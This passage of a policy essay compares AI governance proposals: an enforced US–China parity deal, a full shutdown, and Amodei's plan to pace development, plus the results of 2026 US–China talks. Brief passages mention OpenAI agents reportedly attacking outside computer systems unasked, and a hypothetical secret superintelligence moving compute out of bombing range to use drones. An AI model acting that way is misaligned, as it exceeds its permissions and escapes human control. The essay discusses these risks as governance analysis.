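Tom Davidson, another critic, compares those chips to dry tinder. The plan would let countries accumulate huge amounts of computing power while keeping it out of the most dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly redirect it to that research. Kokotajlo accepts that the race might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

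Suppose a country would have needed 12 months to reach decisive capability when the deal began, and that its speed rises with the square root of its compute. With ten times the compute, it would need 3.8 months, and with a hundred times, 1.2 months. Destroying the added chips would still leave the country with the published methods and its expert-level models. If these doubled its speed, it would need six months, not the original 12.

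The paper seriously considers a version of the plan that restricts chips more and algorithms less. One supporter thinks heavily limiting the chip supply might gain 15 to 30 years. Each version has a different weakness. Slowing algorithmic progress protects against hidden projects, while limiting chips would make it less dangerous if a participant openly left the plan.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that the AI Futures Project replied to, objects that the plan gives the two governments a way to punish each other but no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, trade threats and yell until both agree to a ban. The critique questions whether the plan is to settle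 disputes through regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Governments might also find the threat of destruction hard to use well, because they would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another to tell them that a dangerous AI project was under way. And a country might destroy compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Suppose the two economies are equal, but America depends on the vulnerable data centres for 40 per cent of its output and China for only 20 per cent. If both lost all of that output, China's economy would be a third larger than America's. Friedman adds that exposed data centres invite preemption or seizure, and that a false alarm might lead a government to destroy them. Canada and Mongolia would also have their own interests.

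The reply acknowledges internal debate over how much structure to impose and welcomes a better design. It argues that even without one, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race. That comparison is fair, but a government would have to accept a new and definite vulnerability to reduce a danger it might not believe in.

To keep either government from breaking away near the end, the plan would give AI systems control of things such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once both sides were very confident that their systems were safe. Human leaders would continue to make ordinary policy. This could solve the commitment problem, but only if each government trusted the system that restrained the other.

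### Equality with an authoritarian rival

Many American critics object to parity itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that American companies would largely obey an AI treaty while the Chinese Communist Party made sure Chinese ones did not. It compares this to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under arms control. NIPP also argues that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

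The plan's inspections are meant to answer the first objection, since they are designed on the assumption that China would try to cheat. They don't answer the second, because the United States would lose its lead under a shared limit even if China obeyed every rule, and Anthropic considers it essential to keep one. Kokotajlo replies that the leader is in danger too, because it might lose control of its own AI, or an American president might use superintelligence to end democracy at home.

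Some proponents of an enforced tie think China would accept one because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. It puts the American lead at about eight months, but notes that China produces more batteries, industrial robots and electricity than the United States, and is a confident rising power. These proponents answer that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

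The two countries might still find no terms that both accept. Mowshowitz reports that some critics think China would accept equality but not permanent American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no deal is possible, however well inspections work. Mowshowitz agrees that finding acceptable terms would be difficult, but points out that many agreements looked impossible until governments badly needed them.

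Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies depend so much on American progress that slowing America would slow China as well. If America is eight months ahead and halves its pace, China would catch up in 16 months at full speed, but would need 32 months if it slowed to three-quarters of its former pace. The more China depends on American research, the longer Washington could therefore wait for a reply.

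Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote Plan A give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

### Stopping instead of keeping pace

The paper also describes Plan S, a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. Its supporters want to delay superintelligence for more than 25 years to give researchers time to understand it and perhaps make the world better able to handle it. The paper calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A, but raises the concern that the agreement would not last.

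Astral Codex Ten points to the record of arms control. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If an agreement has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years, its risk of collapse is about 6.7 per cent a year, and its chance of lasting 25 years is 18 per cent. With a risk of 2 per cent a year, that chance would be 60 per cent.

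The agreement's collapse would be less dangerous if the countries had also destroyed what they would need to race. One participant in the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines those factories use. Rebuilding the industry and training new systems might then take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could try to revive the agreement.

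The main concern about destroying the chip industry is that a small hidden project would matter more. If everyone else had given up advanced computing, 100,000 hidden chips might provide a strategic advantage that they could not provide under Plan A. The proposal's defender replied that the chips would wear out and that a hidden AI would have few factories or robots to use. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secret superintelligence could plan how to move a few per cent of the declared compute out of easy bombing range, then use it together with the huge existing robot economy and drone army. Neither side thinks it is obvious which situation would be more dangerous.

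### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons from that summer: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

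Amodei proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. Companies would first give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. His essay links to a public statement, also called "Pacing the Frontier".

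Other companies have expressed similar aims. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic's call for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the industry's pace, and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordination to slow development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects experts' assessments of the commitments company leaders made that September.

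*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He also wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking safety cooperation with China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that a week later Amodei supported a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

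Amodei also announced in the second essay that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But one company can't slow frontier progress much when its rivals keep going and its own smaller-scale research continues.

| | Plan A | Plan S | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced development** | Continues under a shared limit | Stops | Continues more slowly |
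| **American lead** | Ends | Loses most of its importance | Continues |
| **Chips** | Both countries track and control them | Countries might destroy many of them | The United States keeps its export controls |
| **China's consent** | Needed from the start | Needed from the start | Needed only for the third step |

Amodei's plan could begin sooner, because its first two steps don't need China's cooperation. But if the American lead is about eight months, a slowdown must set the United States back less than eight months relative to China to preserve any of it. A delay of a year or two would therefore require tighter export controls to widen the lead, or a comparable slowdown in China. Beijing would have less reason to agree to slow down on these terms than under Plan A, because it would remain behind.

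### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help either government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, but it doesn't provide information about how many chips each has or what those chips are used for.

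Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

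These steps meet very little of Plan A:

| Condition in Plan A | Position after the Shenzhen talks |
|---|---|
| Regular contact between the governments | Partly met by the dialogue and incident channel |
| Agreement that AI needs shared limits | Accepted in general terms, without details |
| Joint control of new chips and a census of existing ones | No announced agreement |
| Mutual inspection of data centres | No announced agreement |
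| A shared limit on capability and published research | No announced agreement |
| A way for each side to destroy the other's new compute | No announced agreement |

The dialogue could become more useful if it grew into steady work between officials. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in regular contact, instead of leaders who sign a treaty and go home. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even though their governments distrusted and spied on each other.

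Current advice is more modest. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and to exclude export controls. They also recommend delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, having seen talks in Geneva stall in 2024. Such talks might build some of the expertise that verification needs, but Plan A would eventually require the two governments to negotiate over chips, which MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out.
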